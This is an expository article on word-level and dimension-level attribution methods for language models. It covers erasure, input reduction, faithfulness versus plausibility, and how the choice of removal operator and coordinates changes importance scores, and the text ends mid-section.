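# Word-level and dimension-level explanations of language models and their reliability

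## What a word or dimension score claims about a model

Feature attribution methods score each word of an input, or each coordinate of a model's internal vectors, by how much it mattered to one of the model's outputs. For a restaurant review that a classifier labels negative, such a method might return 0.6 for "awful", 0.2 for "cold" and 0.01 for "the". These scores are often shown as a heat map, with each word shaded according to its score. Developers use the scores to find shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about, and auditors use them to find out what a decision was based on.

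The need for such methods grew with neural networks. Older language-processing systems often used features that people could name, such as word classes or grammatical relations. Belinkov and Glass (2018) note in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that one could, at least in theory, look up how much importance a statistical model gave to each feature. A neural network takes in lists of numbers and returns a label or a next word, and the steps in between have no names.

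### How a sentence becomes a prediction

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, processes the review "The soup was cold and awful" as a sequence of tokens, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as units that can match whole words or pieces of words. Each token has its own row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's word vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each position in the list is a dimension.

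*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the model as a series of additions. The vectors pass through a stack of hidden layers. In each layer, an attention block adds information from other positions in the sentence, and then a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on each position alone. By the middle of the stack, the vector at "awful" may also hold information about the soup, so a score for that vector is no longer a score for the word alone. The coordinates of hidden vectors are also dimensions. A direction is any line through the space of these vectors, and it usually combines many dimensions.

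A last matrix turns the final vector into logits, raw scores with one for each possible answer. A model that writes text has a logit for every token in its vocabulary; the review classifier has two. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2.0 for "negative" and −1.0 for "positive" give the negative label a probability of about 0.95.

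An explanation needs one of these numbers as its target, the number it explains. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the logit of one class, while *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) gives a log-probability as an example. The choice of target can change whether a word appears to matter. Suppose an edit to one word leaves the logit for "negative" at 2.0 and raises the logit for "positive" from −1.0 to 1.0. The probability of "negative" drops from 0.95 to 0.73, so the edit affects that probability but not the logit for "negative".

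### Scores, rationales and baselines

Let $F(x)$ be the target for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $x'$ be a second input, the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to $x'$. Each $a_i$ is an importance score. A rationale is a cruder explanation, a set of words marked as important without numbers. It often consists of the few words with the highest scores.

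The baseline is there because blame involves a comparison. People who blame a frost for a dead plant have in mind a night without frost, and the baseline plays that part for a network. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for image models and a vector of zeros for text. Zeros do not spell any word, though, and Sarpong and Commey list other options, among them the average input, samples from the training data and a paraphrase of the sentence. Many methods also aim for completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline:

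$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Two people with different baselines are therefore dividing up different quantities, even for the same sentence and the same model.

A word or dimension score describes one output for one input. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) calls this a local explanation and uses "global" for explanations of how a model behaves over a whole data distribution. A high score for "awful" in one review doesn't show that the model relies on the word in general. Averaging local scores over a test set can also hide a word's effects. If "not" raises the target by 0.4 in half the reviews and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half, its average score is zero, even though it changed the target every time.

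### Three readings of one score

A reader who sees a score of 0.6 for the word "awful" may conclude that a slight change in the word's vector would shift the target, that removing the word would change the target, or that the model's internal process relies on the word. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true while another is false, even in a model simple enough to write on one line.

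Suppose a classifier adds up evidence of complaint and stops at 1, so that $F = \min(1, e_1 + e_2 + \dots)$. Each strongly negative word adds 2 and every other word adds nothing. For "The soup was awful" the evidence is 2 and $F$ is 1. Weaken "awful" from 2 to 1.9 and $F$ stays at 1, so the model does not respond to small changes in the word. Take the word away and $F$ falls to 0. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to show how a gradient can be zero for an input that plainly made a difference.)

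Now suppose the review is "The soup was awful and the bread was dreadful." The evidence is 4. Removing either "awful" or "dreadful" lowers it to 2, but $F$ is still 1. Someone who tests only small changes or single removals will report that neither word matters, even though the model adds up both and removing both lowers $F$ to 0.

The input that an output responds to most strongly may not be the one that contributes most to it, even when the output has no ceiling. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hypothetical formula for capital after ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment earns almost ten times what it would in the first. But if a person puts 100,000 dollars into the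 first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first.

Philosophers call the case of the two complaints overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would have broken it. In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first but Billy's would have broken the bottle otherwise, so stopping Suzy still does not save it. The paper is about components inside a network and is cautious about how often such cases occur there. Researchers had already found preemption in language models but not simultaneous overdetermination, and causes often add up, in which case each one has a measurable effect.

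The worry is less speculative for input text, since writers repeat themselves. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports an utterance whose classification stays the same whichever single word is removed. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studies long visual documents that state the same fact more than once. For 41–56% of the items at issue, masking one region makes that region look unnecessary, although removing every copy of the fact changes the answer. *Jevidence* (2026) finds the same limit in question answering, where leaving out one unit of text at a time locates the evidence that human annotators marked only when removing a single marked unit shifts the prediction.

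Removing a word can also make it seem more important than it is. Deleting "was" may lower the target because the result is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data. Lyu and colleagues warn that such a drop need not mean that the deleted word was important.

A vector can also hold information that the model does not use. Belinkov and Glass describe a translation study in which a classifier correctly identified a sentence's tense from the model's vectors about 90% of the time, while only 79% of the translations had the right tense. That gap at most suggests that the model left some tense information unused. Lyu and colleagues cite a clearer result, in which language models encoded tense and number even though an artificial task made both irrelevant to the label. Finding tense in a dimension is therefore only weak evidence that the model uses that dimension.

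### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two properties that many earlier papers had confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that lists the words people say they would rely on themselves would be entirely plausible but unrelated to the model.

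An auditor has to be able to read an explanation, but how plausible it looks is not evidence about the model. Suppose a heat map for a sentiment classifier highlights "the" and "a". Either the model relies on those words, perhaps because of a quirk in the training data, or the explanation is wrong. If the model does rely on them, that is a bug the developer would want to find, but might miss after choosing an explanation method for its sensible-looking heat maps. Ancona and colleagues object to judging attributions by eye because people favour the explanations they expect.

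Unfaithful explanations can have serious consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. Lyu and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pay almost no attention to "he" and "she" while its predictions still relied on gender, so its attention weights did not reveal this. In US consumer credit, faithfulness is a legal requirement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) quotes the official interpretation of the rules on loan refusals, under which the stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

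Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings from any test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. They also exclude gold labels, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. In their example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

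Nobody can inspect a model's "true reasoning process" directly, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers rely on three assumptions instead. One of these, the Model Assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains identically behaving models differently. Sundararajan and colleagues require the same of attributions, under the name implementation invariance, because they think credit for an output should go to the inputs and not to the model's internal structure. Lyu and colleagues disagree, because sorting algorithms all return the same list by very different steps and it would be odd if one explanation fitted them all. The two sides seem to mean different things by a score. Models with identical outputs on every input should get identical scores if a score describes what the output would be without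 a word, but their scores can differ if it describes the internal process.

The Prediction Assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations of near-identical cases should be near-identical. This assumption is more useful for refuting an explanation method than for confirming one. A single pair of near-identical cases with clearly different explanations counts against the method, but confirming it would take a very large number of inputs. The assumption is also harder to apply to text, because even the smallest edit replaces one discrete symbol with another.

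Heat maps depend on the Linearity Assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse it, and it fails for the review of the awful soup and dreadful bread. Removing either "awful" or "dreadful" alone changes $F$ by 0, so each word should score 0. Removing both changes $F$ by 1, so the two scores should sum to 1. No pair of scores can meet both conditions. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the five methods they compare, the scores match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly.

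Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heat map as a testable claim. The usual test is erasure, which removes the top-ranked words and measures the change in the target; comprehensiveness and sufficiency are formal versions of it. They expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or region of inputs.

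The 2020 definition of faithfulness is still in use, but there is no agreed way to measure it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as measurable only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a set tolerance, and the model's training must have covered interventions of that kind. For example, a model trained only on whole sentences would not meet the second condition if the interventions were sentences with words removed.

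Shanklin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the explanations themselves, which don't specify what they claim. A rationale can mean that the prediction depends on the selected words or that those words are enough to support it, and the rationale doesn't indicate which. Similarly, an attribution can be a forecast of how the target will change or only a ranking. An explanation can't be called accurate or inaccurate until someone specifies its claim.

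### What the methods need and what they return

A user's access to the model often determines which method they can use, regardless of these arguments. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces provide neither attention weights nor gradients, the rates at which the target changes as each dimension changes. Users of these interfaces can only alter the input and observe the output, and for a graded score they need the target's value as well as the final label. Methods also differ in how much computation they need. Removing words one at a time takes a new run of the model for each word, while a plain gradient covers all the words in one forward and one backward pass. The families of methods below often disagree about the same prediction.

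| Family | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure of words | Outputs only | The change in the target for each word or set of words |
| Erasure of dimensions or directions | Internals that the user can alter | The change in the target for each dimension or direction |
| Gradients | Gradients; for some methods also a baseline | A score per dimension, usually pooled into one per word |
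| Surrogate models (LIME) | Outputs for many altered copies of the input | Each word's weight in a simple model fitted around that input |
| Shapley values | Outputs for many partial inputs, and a rule for absent words | Each word's share of the difference from the baseline |
| Attention | Internals: the attention weights | A weight for each pair of positions, in every head of every layer |
| Relevance propagation | Internals: weights and activations | A share of the target per dimension, usually pooled into one per word |

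## Measuring a word's importance by removing it

The simplest way to find out whether a model needed a word is to delete the word and run the model again. Many explanation methods build on this idea. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 of them by three choices: how to remove an input, which model behaviour to measure and how to turn the changes into scores. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes a difference in outcome between two cases to the one circumstance in which the cases differ. This condition is hard to meet in text, because deleting a word also shortens the sentence and often breaks its grammar.

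### Leave-one-out

The basic method, leave-one-out, works through a sentence $x$ one word at a time:

1. Run the model on the whole sentence and record the target, $F(x)$.
2. Delete word $i$, run the model on the shorter sentence $x_{-i}$ and record $F(x_{-i})$.
3. Subtract the second number from the first, put the word back and go on to the next word.

The importance score of word $i$ is therefore

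$$a_i = F(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

Suppose a classifier gives "The soup was cold and awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If the probability falls to 0.60 without "awful" and to 0.93 without "cold", then "awful" scores 0.35 and "cold" scores 0.02. A word whose removal raises the probability gets a negative score. The scores need not add up to a fixed total, so leave-one-out does not satisfy completeness.

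Seven runs are enough for this six-word sentence, but a prompt can contain many thousands of tokens. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates all of a prompt's leave-one-out scores together. Up to logarithmic factors, the computing resources it needs depend on the size of the model's computation and the accuracy required, with no separate factor for the number of tokens. Researchers also remove units larger than words. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes one component at a time from the record of an AI agent's steps and measures how much the average log-probability of the agent's later behaviour falls.

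A word's importance score also depends on which label it is computed for. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) subtracts probabilities of the label that the model predicted, while *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) uses the correct label. The two labels are the same when the model is right. When it is wrong, a high score for the predicted label marks a word that supported the mistake, and a high score for the correct label marks a word that supported the right answer.

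### Relative change and the model's confidence

*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) credits Li and colleagues with the first use of word deletion in language processing. Their score is a relative change and not a plain difference. For an example $e$ with correct label $c$, they define

$$S = -\log P(c \mid e)$$

which is 0 when the model is certain of the correct label and grows as the model's probability for that label falls. They then erase a word $w$, compute the new value $S_{-w}$ and average the relative change over all test examples that contain the word:

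$$I(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{e}\left(\frac{S - S_{-w}}{S}\right)$$

The printed formula has the wrong sign for the paper's results. Erasing a helpful word lowers $P$ and so raises $S$, which makes the numerator negative, but helpful words have positive scores in the tables. The printed fraction also equals one minus a nonnegative ratio, so it cannot exceed 1, but the highest score in the tables is 104. The tables must use $(S_{-w} - S)/S$, and the scores below use the same sign.

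Dividing by $S$ has a large effect when a model is confident. Suppose erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.50 in two reviews, from 0.90 in the first and from 0.99 in the second. In the first, $S$ rises from 0.105 to 0.693, so the score is $(0.693 - 0.105)/0.105$, or about 5.6. In the second, $S$ starts at 0.010 and the score is about 68.

| Way of scoring the change | From 0.90 to 0.50 | From 0.99 to 0.50 |
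|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Difference in log-probability | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Relative change in $S$ | 5.6 | 68 |

These events have similar sizes on the first two scales, but on the third, one is twelve times as large as the other. A few confident predictions can then dominate the average. If nine reviews score 1 and a tenth scores 68, the average is 7.7.

Li and colleagues' main comparison is between three networks trained to sort movie-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The first is a standard recurrent network (RNN), which reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. The second is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps, and the third is a Bi-LSTM, which reads in both directions. Their accuracies were 45.3%, 50.1% and 52.6%. "Masterpiece" had an importance score of 104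 in the Bi-LSTM, 32 in the LSTM and 3.3 in the RNN, and most of the other sentiment words the paper compares follow the same order. The paper concludes that the Bi-LSTM is the most sensitive to such words and suggests that the gates are the reason.

Differences in the models' confidence could produce the same scores. If erasing "masterpiece" from one review left all three models at 0.50, starting probabilities of 0.9934 for the Bi-LSTM, 0.979 for the LSTM and 0.851 for the RNN would give scores of 104, 32 and 3.3. The Bi-LSTM's score would be about three times the LSTM's, even though the two models lost almost the same amount of probability (0.49 and 0.48). The real starting probabilities may have been different, but we can't tell from the score alone whether a model depends more on a word or was more confident to begin with. The order of the models also varies by word, since "hated" scores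 higher in the RNN (4.3) than in the LSTM (3.5).

The rankings within each model are better evidence. "Masterpiece", "dreadful" and "pathetic" are among the top ten words for all three networks, and nearly every other word on those lists also expresses an opinion. Confidence still affects these rankings, because some words occur mainly in reviews that are easy to classify, but confidence alone is unlikely to explain why the lists contain so many opinion words.

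### Words that push towards the wrong label

Some words had negative scores, so the model did better without them. The most extreme in the Bi-LSTM was "revelatory", which scored −0.90 in a sentence labelled negative, "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". This score means that erasing the word reduced $S$ to a tenth of its value. For example, if the model had given the correct label a probability of 0.05, erasing the word would have raised it to 0.74. Negative scores can't go below −1, while positive ones have no upper limit, so their sizes are not comparable.

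Li and colleagues read through the most negative scores and found four patterns:

- A sentiment word describes the film's content and expresses no opinion of it, as when a film "evokes shame" among its characters.
- The context reverses the word's usual sentiment, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- The word describes something that isn't the case, or is ironic, as in "i should be enjoying this".
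- The word belongs to a concession, like the praise for one actor in an otherwise flat film.

This may be the paper's most useful result for developers, because they can use each pattern to write new test sentences for the model. But the patterns come from reading a list, and the paper doesn't count how many errors each one explains. Some entries fit none of the patterns. For example, "captivating" scores −0.76 in "a captivating cross-cultural comedy of manners", which is labeled positive. Since there are five classes, a likely explanation is that the word pushed the model from "positive" to "very positive", which is a much smaller mistake than reading praise as criticism.

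### The smallest set of words that flips the label

A word's score also gives no indication of how many words would have to go before the model changed its decision. Li and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set $D$ of words whose removal gives the example a new label $L$:

$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad L_{e-D} \neq L_e$$

*Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) traces this way of explaining decisions to earlier work by Martens and Provost on document classification. Martens and Provost looked for an irreducible set of words, one whose removal flips the label but no longer does so if any of the words is put back. An irreducible set need not be the smallest. For example, if removing "awful" flips a label, and removing "cold" and "late" together also flips it but removing either alone does not, both sets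 are irreducible but only the first has the minimum size.

Checking every set is impossible for all but short texts, since a review of 120 words has about $10^{36}$ of them. Martens and Provost used a best-first search, which extends the most promising set found so far. Ramon and colleagues report that it failed to find any flipping set for some nonlinear models. Li and colleagues instead trained a second model by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its choices. This second model goes through the text and decides for each word whether to keep it ($z_t = 0$) or remove it ($z_t = 1$), while the classifier stays fixed. Its reward is

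$$R = \frac{1}{|D|}\,\mathbf{1}(L_{e-D} \neq L_e) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s} \sum_{t \in s} |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is zero unless the label flips, and it shrinks as the set grows, so a flip with four words scores 0.25 and a flip with eight scores 0.125. The second term subtracts $\gamma$ for every switch between keeping and removing within a sentence $s$, which favours unbroken phrases. This penalty can work against the original objective of finding the smallest set. Flipping the label by removing two separate words from the middle of a sentence takes four switches and scores $1/2 - 4\gamma$, while flipping it by removing a three-word phrase takes two and scores $1/3 - 2\gamma$. The larger set therefore scores higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 1/12.

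The researchers tested the method on about 870,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews with separate scores from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location. Reviewers who like a hotel tend to like everything about it, so for each aspect the researchers selected the 50,000 reviews in which its score differed most from the others. They used the method to explain two classifiers, a Bi-LSTM and a memory network that uses attention to weight words and sentences. The method often removed phrases about the right aspect. For the Bi-LSTM, it had to remove more words to change the prediction and sometimes removed passages about other aspects. The researchers take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model.

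Both classifiers were weak. The Bi-LSTM chose the right score out of five for 29.8% of reviews on rooms, 30.5% on value, 37.5% on service and 51.4% on location. The memory network reached between 38.0% and 54.0%, and an older type of classifier that used only words and word pairs beat it on rooms and value. The low accuracy doesn't discredit the flipping sets, because anyone can delete the words and see the label change. But it is a reason to doubt that the classifier understood what guests thought of the rooms, even though the phrases look sensible. The flip also doesn't show whether a smaller or quite different set would have worked too.

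### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues did the opposite and removed the words that seemed unimportant. Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the remaining words, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end ought to be the ones the model needed.

They tried this on three tasks in which the model receives two inputs, and shortened only one of them. For questions about a paragraph or an image, they shortened the question. In textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they shortened the second sentence. They estimated importance from gradients to save time, and this selected the same words for removal as actual deletion did. The search also tried several of the least important words at each step, to find the shortest version that kept the prediction.

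The remaining text averaged 2.3 words for reading comprehension, 1.5 for entailment and 2.3 for image questions. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People found the reduced texts hard to understand. On reading comprehension, crowd workers scored 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the reduced ones. Their accuracy on image questions fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. The model, by construction, still answered all of these examples correctly. Workers did only slightly worse on sentence pairs whose answer was "neutral" (55.4% with the full text and 52.7% with the reduced text), perhaps because people choose "neutral" when a sentence gives them too little information. When asked to choose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words left after random deletions,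 they were split almost evenly on most tasks.

Given the paragraph, "did" was enough to keep the answer, but that doesn't make it the reason for the answer to the full question. Feng and colleagues attribute such remnants mainly to overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to become unsure when a question stops making sense. To test this, they trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed (from 77.4% to 78.0% in reading comprehension), but the reduced reading comprehension questions grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, and "did" became "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened texts had no such effect. Two models that do equally well on normal questions can therefore keep very different words, which suggests that the remaining words depend heavily on how a model handles incomplete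 text.

Shortcuts may also explain some of the leftover words. Entailment sentences reduced using one model led a model with a different design to make the same prediction 81.3% of the time. That would be surprising if the leftover words reflected only the first model's quirks, but a shared cue in the training data would explain it. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) uses a version of input reduction to find shortcuts, masking words until the prediction changes and keeping the last version before the change as a candidate.

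Input reduction also shows that a low importance score can be accurate even when it looks wrong. One paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised before the Super Bowl. The model correctly answered a question about where the Broncos had practised. Input reduction then removed "Broncos" first, and the model's confidence stayed at about 0.9, although nobody could tell which team the question meant without that word. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the model rather than in the score, because the model was making little use of the team's name.

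Current language models can also produce the same output after much of the prompt is deleted. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted tokens from ordinary prompts as long as the model's continuation stayed identical. They could shorten more than 99.5% of the prompts, by an average of 23.8 tokens out of about 39. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, applied delta debugging, a software-testing technique that shrinks an input to a small part that still triggers a bug. Their prompt contained a worked example of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models, they removed an average of 65.3% of the example's characters without changing the formulas in the output. The cuts removed most of the ordinary prose but left most of the labels and formulas. The remaining text makes sense to a reader,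 unlike "did", probably because the models had to copy the example's format.

### Ways to make a word absent

All these results depend on the removal operator, the rule for making a word absent. Each operator involves an assumption about how the model handles the remaining input.

| Removal operator | What the model receives | Assumption behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter sentence | The model handles broken sentences as it handles normal ones |
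| Unknown-word token | A token that stands for any word outside the vocabulary | An unfamiliar word counts as no word |
| Mask token | A token that marks a hidden word | Training taught the model that this token carries no information |
| Zero or padding vector | A vector that spells no word | The model treats the vector as an absence |
| Substitute text | The sentence with other words in the gap | The substitutes are what the writer might have written instead |

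*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) shows what can go wrong with the first two. Suppose a classifier labels any ungrammatical sentence as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", and the positive score drops sharply. Deleting other words would also make the sentence ungrammatical, so many words in positive reviews would seem important and hardly any in negative ones, regardless of their meaning.

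This may be a small problem in practice when only one word is removed. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, deleted one token at a time from the inputs of classifiers based on BERT, a widely used language model. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points on sentiment, 4.9 on entailment and 1.1 on reading comprehension. These averages could still hide individual sentences in which the broken grammar caused the error.

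Replacing a word with a mask token avoids the broken sentence that deleting it would leave, but only some models have learned what the token means. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks words in prompts and argues that this removes their meaning without creating out-of-distribution inputs, unlike zero vectors or averages. That argument is reasonable for BERT, which learned to fill in masked words. Most models that write text are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token from the ones before it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that autoregressive models never learned a signal for missing information.

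Harbecke and Alt prefer substitutes. They let a language model propose words for the gap and average the classifier's output over them, weighted by how likely each word is:

$$F(x_{-i}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, F(x \text{ with } w \text{ in place of } x_i)$$

One example is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending." Deleting "forced" hardly changes the prediction, because the rest is still an insult. Replacing it with "cold" keeps the review negative, but replacing it with "warm" or "beautiful" lowers the probability of the negative label to below 0.001. The word therefore scores high under substitution and low under deletion. Both results are valid, because deletion compares "forced" with no word at all, while substitution compares it with other words the critic might have used. Over whole test sets, the correlation between the two kinds of score was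 0.60 for entailment, 0.52 for sentiment and only 0.25 for judging grammar, where deleting a word can itself change the right answer.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over a feature's likely values, given the rest of the input, is the only way of removing it that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But this method gives very predictable words scores close to zero. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is hidden, so nearly all the weight in the average falls on the original word. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights three times, and the score for "hot" stayed near zero each time. BERT guessed the hidden word correctly in 49% to 65% of cases across their three datasets, so this affects a lot of text. The score measures how much information a word adds to its context, so it can be near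 zero even if the classifier relies entirely on that word.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* applies a related idea to models that write text. It keeps the word's position in the prompt but lets any token in the vocabulary fill it, then calculates the effect on the response from the model's next-token probabilities.

### Why redundant words score zero

In the review with the awful soup and the dreadful bread, each complaint scores zero as long as the other is present, and changing the removal operator does not fix this. *ModelLens* (2026) reports a measured case of such overlap in a system that predicts which AI model will suit a task. The model's name and its written description each helped a lot alone but added little when the other was present, and removing one feature at a time obscured this.

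Redundancy can also mislead people about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a leave-one-out method to distinguish answers based on the supplied passages from answers based on the model's prior knowledge. If no passage has a positive score, the method attributes the answer to prior knowledge. But two passages that state the same fact could both score zero, in which case the method would attribute the answer to prior knowledge even though it came from the prompt.

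Input reduction has the reverse problem. In the restaurant review, "awful" and "dreadful" both start with zero importance, so the procedure may delete either one first. If it deletes "awful", "dreadful" becomes essential and stays to the end. Deleting "dreadful" first would have kept "awful" instead. Likewise, each piece of the cores that Alfageeh and colleagues found is necessary once the rest of the example is gone, but may not be necessary in the full prompt. In one question that Feng and colleagues reduced, removing a single other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word at the second step to the least important at the third.

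A search for the smallest flipping set finds both complaints, because only removing the two together changes the label. But it doesn't divide the credit between them, and a search that adds one word at a time has nothing to guide it after the first removal, which leaves the label unchanged. Testing pairs as well as single words would help here, but it would require 4,950 extra runs for a text of 100 words and would still miss a point the writer made three times. LIME and Shapley values avoid testing every combination by scoring each word from its effect across many partial versions of the text.

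## Measuring the importance of vector dimensions and directions

Researchers can also apply erasure to a vector inside a model by setting one coordinate to zero, running the rest of the model as usual and measuring the change in the target. These scores are harder to interpret than word scores because a dimension has no meaning a person could look up. A dimension may not even be a natural part of the model, since the same network can often run on a different set of coordinates.

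### Erasing one dimension at a time

Li and colleagues tested 50-dimensional vectors from word2vec and GloVe, two methods that give every word a single fixed vector. They trained small networks on eight tasks. In three, the network tagged each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the type of name it belonged to or its place in a phrase. In the other five, the network received one word's vector and predicted the word's prefix, suffix, sentiment, length or frequency. They then zeroed one input dimension at a time and scored it by the relative change in $S$, as they had for words.

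With word2vec, several dimensions mattered, and related tasks often shared them. Part-of-speech tagging and phrase tagging both relied on dimension 34, for example. With GloVe, dimension 31 dominated almost every task. When the researchers removed it and trained new networks, dimension 26 dominated instead. The networks relied on most of the other dimensions only after the researchers had removed both.

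| GloVe dimensions available | Part of speech | Names | Phrases | Sentiment | Frequency (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 91.2% | 95.4% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 0.349 |
| All but 31 | 91.5% | 95.4% | 92.1% | 81.8% | 0.355 |
| All but 31 and 26 | 91.4% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 86.0% | 0.413 |

Removing the two dominant dimensions made almost no difference to accuracy. The small drop in sentiment accuracy is probably noise, since that test had only 446 words and the drop disappeared when dimension 26 was also removed. Accuracy on prefixes, suffixes and word length stayed within a point of its original level. However, the error in predicting how common a word is rose by 18%.

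This exception fits the fact that both dimensions contain information about word frequency. Frequency correlates with the size of the value in dimension 31 ($R^2 = 0.55$) and, more weakly, in dimension 26 ($R^2 = 0.27$). Li and colleagues suggest that the networks used these dimensions because frequency is a helpful cue, but could get enough information elsewhere when the dimensions were unavailable.

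Erasing a dimension from a trained network therefore shows whether that network uses it. Removing the dimension before training tests whether a network can learn the task without it. Dimension 31 was important to almost all the networks but unnecessary for at least seven of the eight tasks. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model relies on needs the first test. A developer who wants to stop a model from using a cue should also run the second, because the retrained model may rely on a substitute.

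A dimension's importance also depended on how the network was trained. Dropout, a training technique that zeroes random values so that a network can't depend too much on any of them, greatly reduced the influence of dimensions 31 and 26 on most tasks. But it also lowered part-of-speech accuracy to 85.7% and raised the frequency error to 0.861. Dropout exposes networks to many zeros during training, so inputs with erased dimensions are less unusual for them.

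In the hidden layers of the part-of-speech network, scores were generally lower and more even than at the input. Li and colleagues conclude that the later layers spread information over many units, which makes the decision robust to the loss of any one unit. The scores could also be even because the network stores a piece of information along a direction that mixes all 50 dimensions. Each dimension would then get a small score, even though the position along that direction, a single number, contains all of that information.

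### The same model in different coordinates

A model with two dimensions is enough to show the problem. Let the target be $F = w \cdot x$, with input $x = (1, 1)$ and weights $w = (1, 1)$. The target is 2, and erasing either coordinate lowers it by 1, so each coordinate scores 1. Now rotate both vectors clockwise by 45 degrees:

$$x = (1,1) \rightarrow (\sqrt{2},\, 0), \qquad w = (1,1) \rightarrow (\sqrt{2},\, 0)$$

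The target is still $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} + 0 = 2$, but erasing the first coordinate now removes all of it and erasing the second removes nothing. Rotating both $w$ and $x$ leaves the output unchanged for every input $x$, because a rotation matrix $Q$ satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$ and so $(Qw) \cdot (Qx) = w^\top Q^\top Q x = w \cdot x$.

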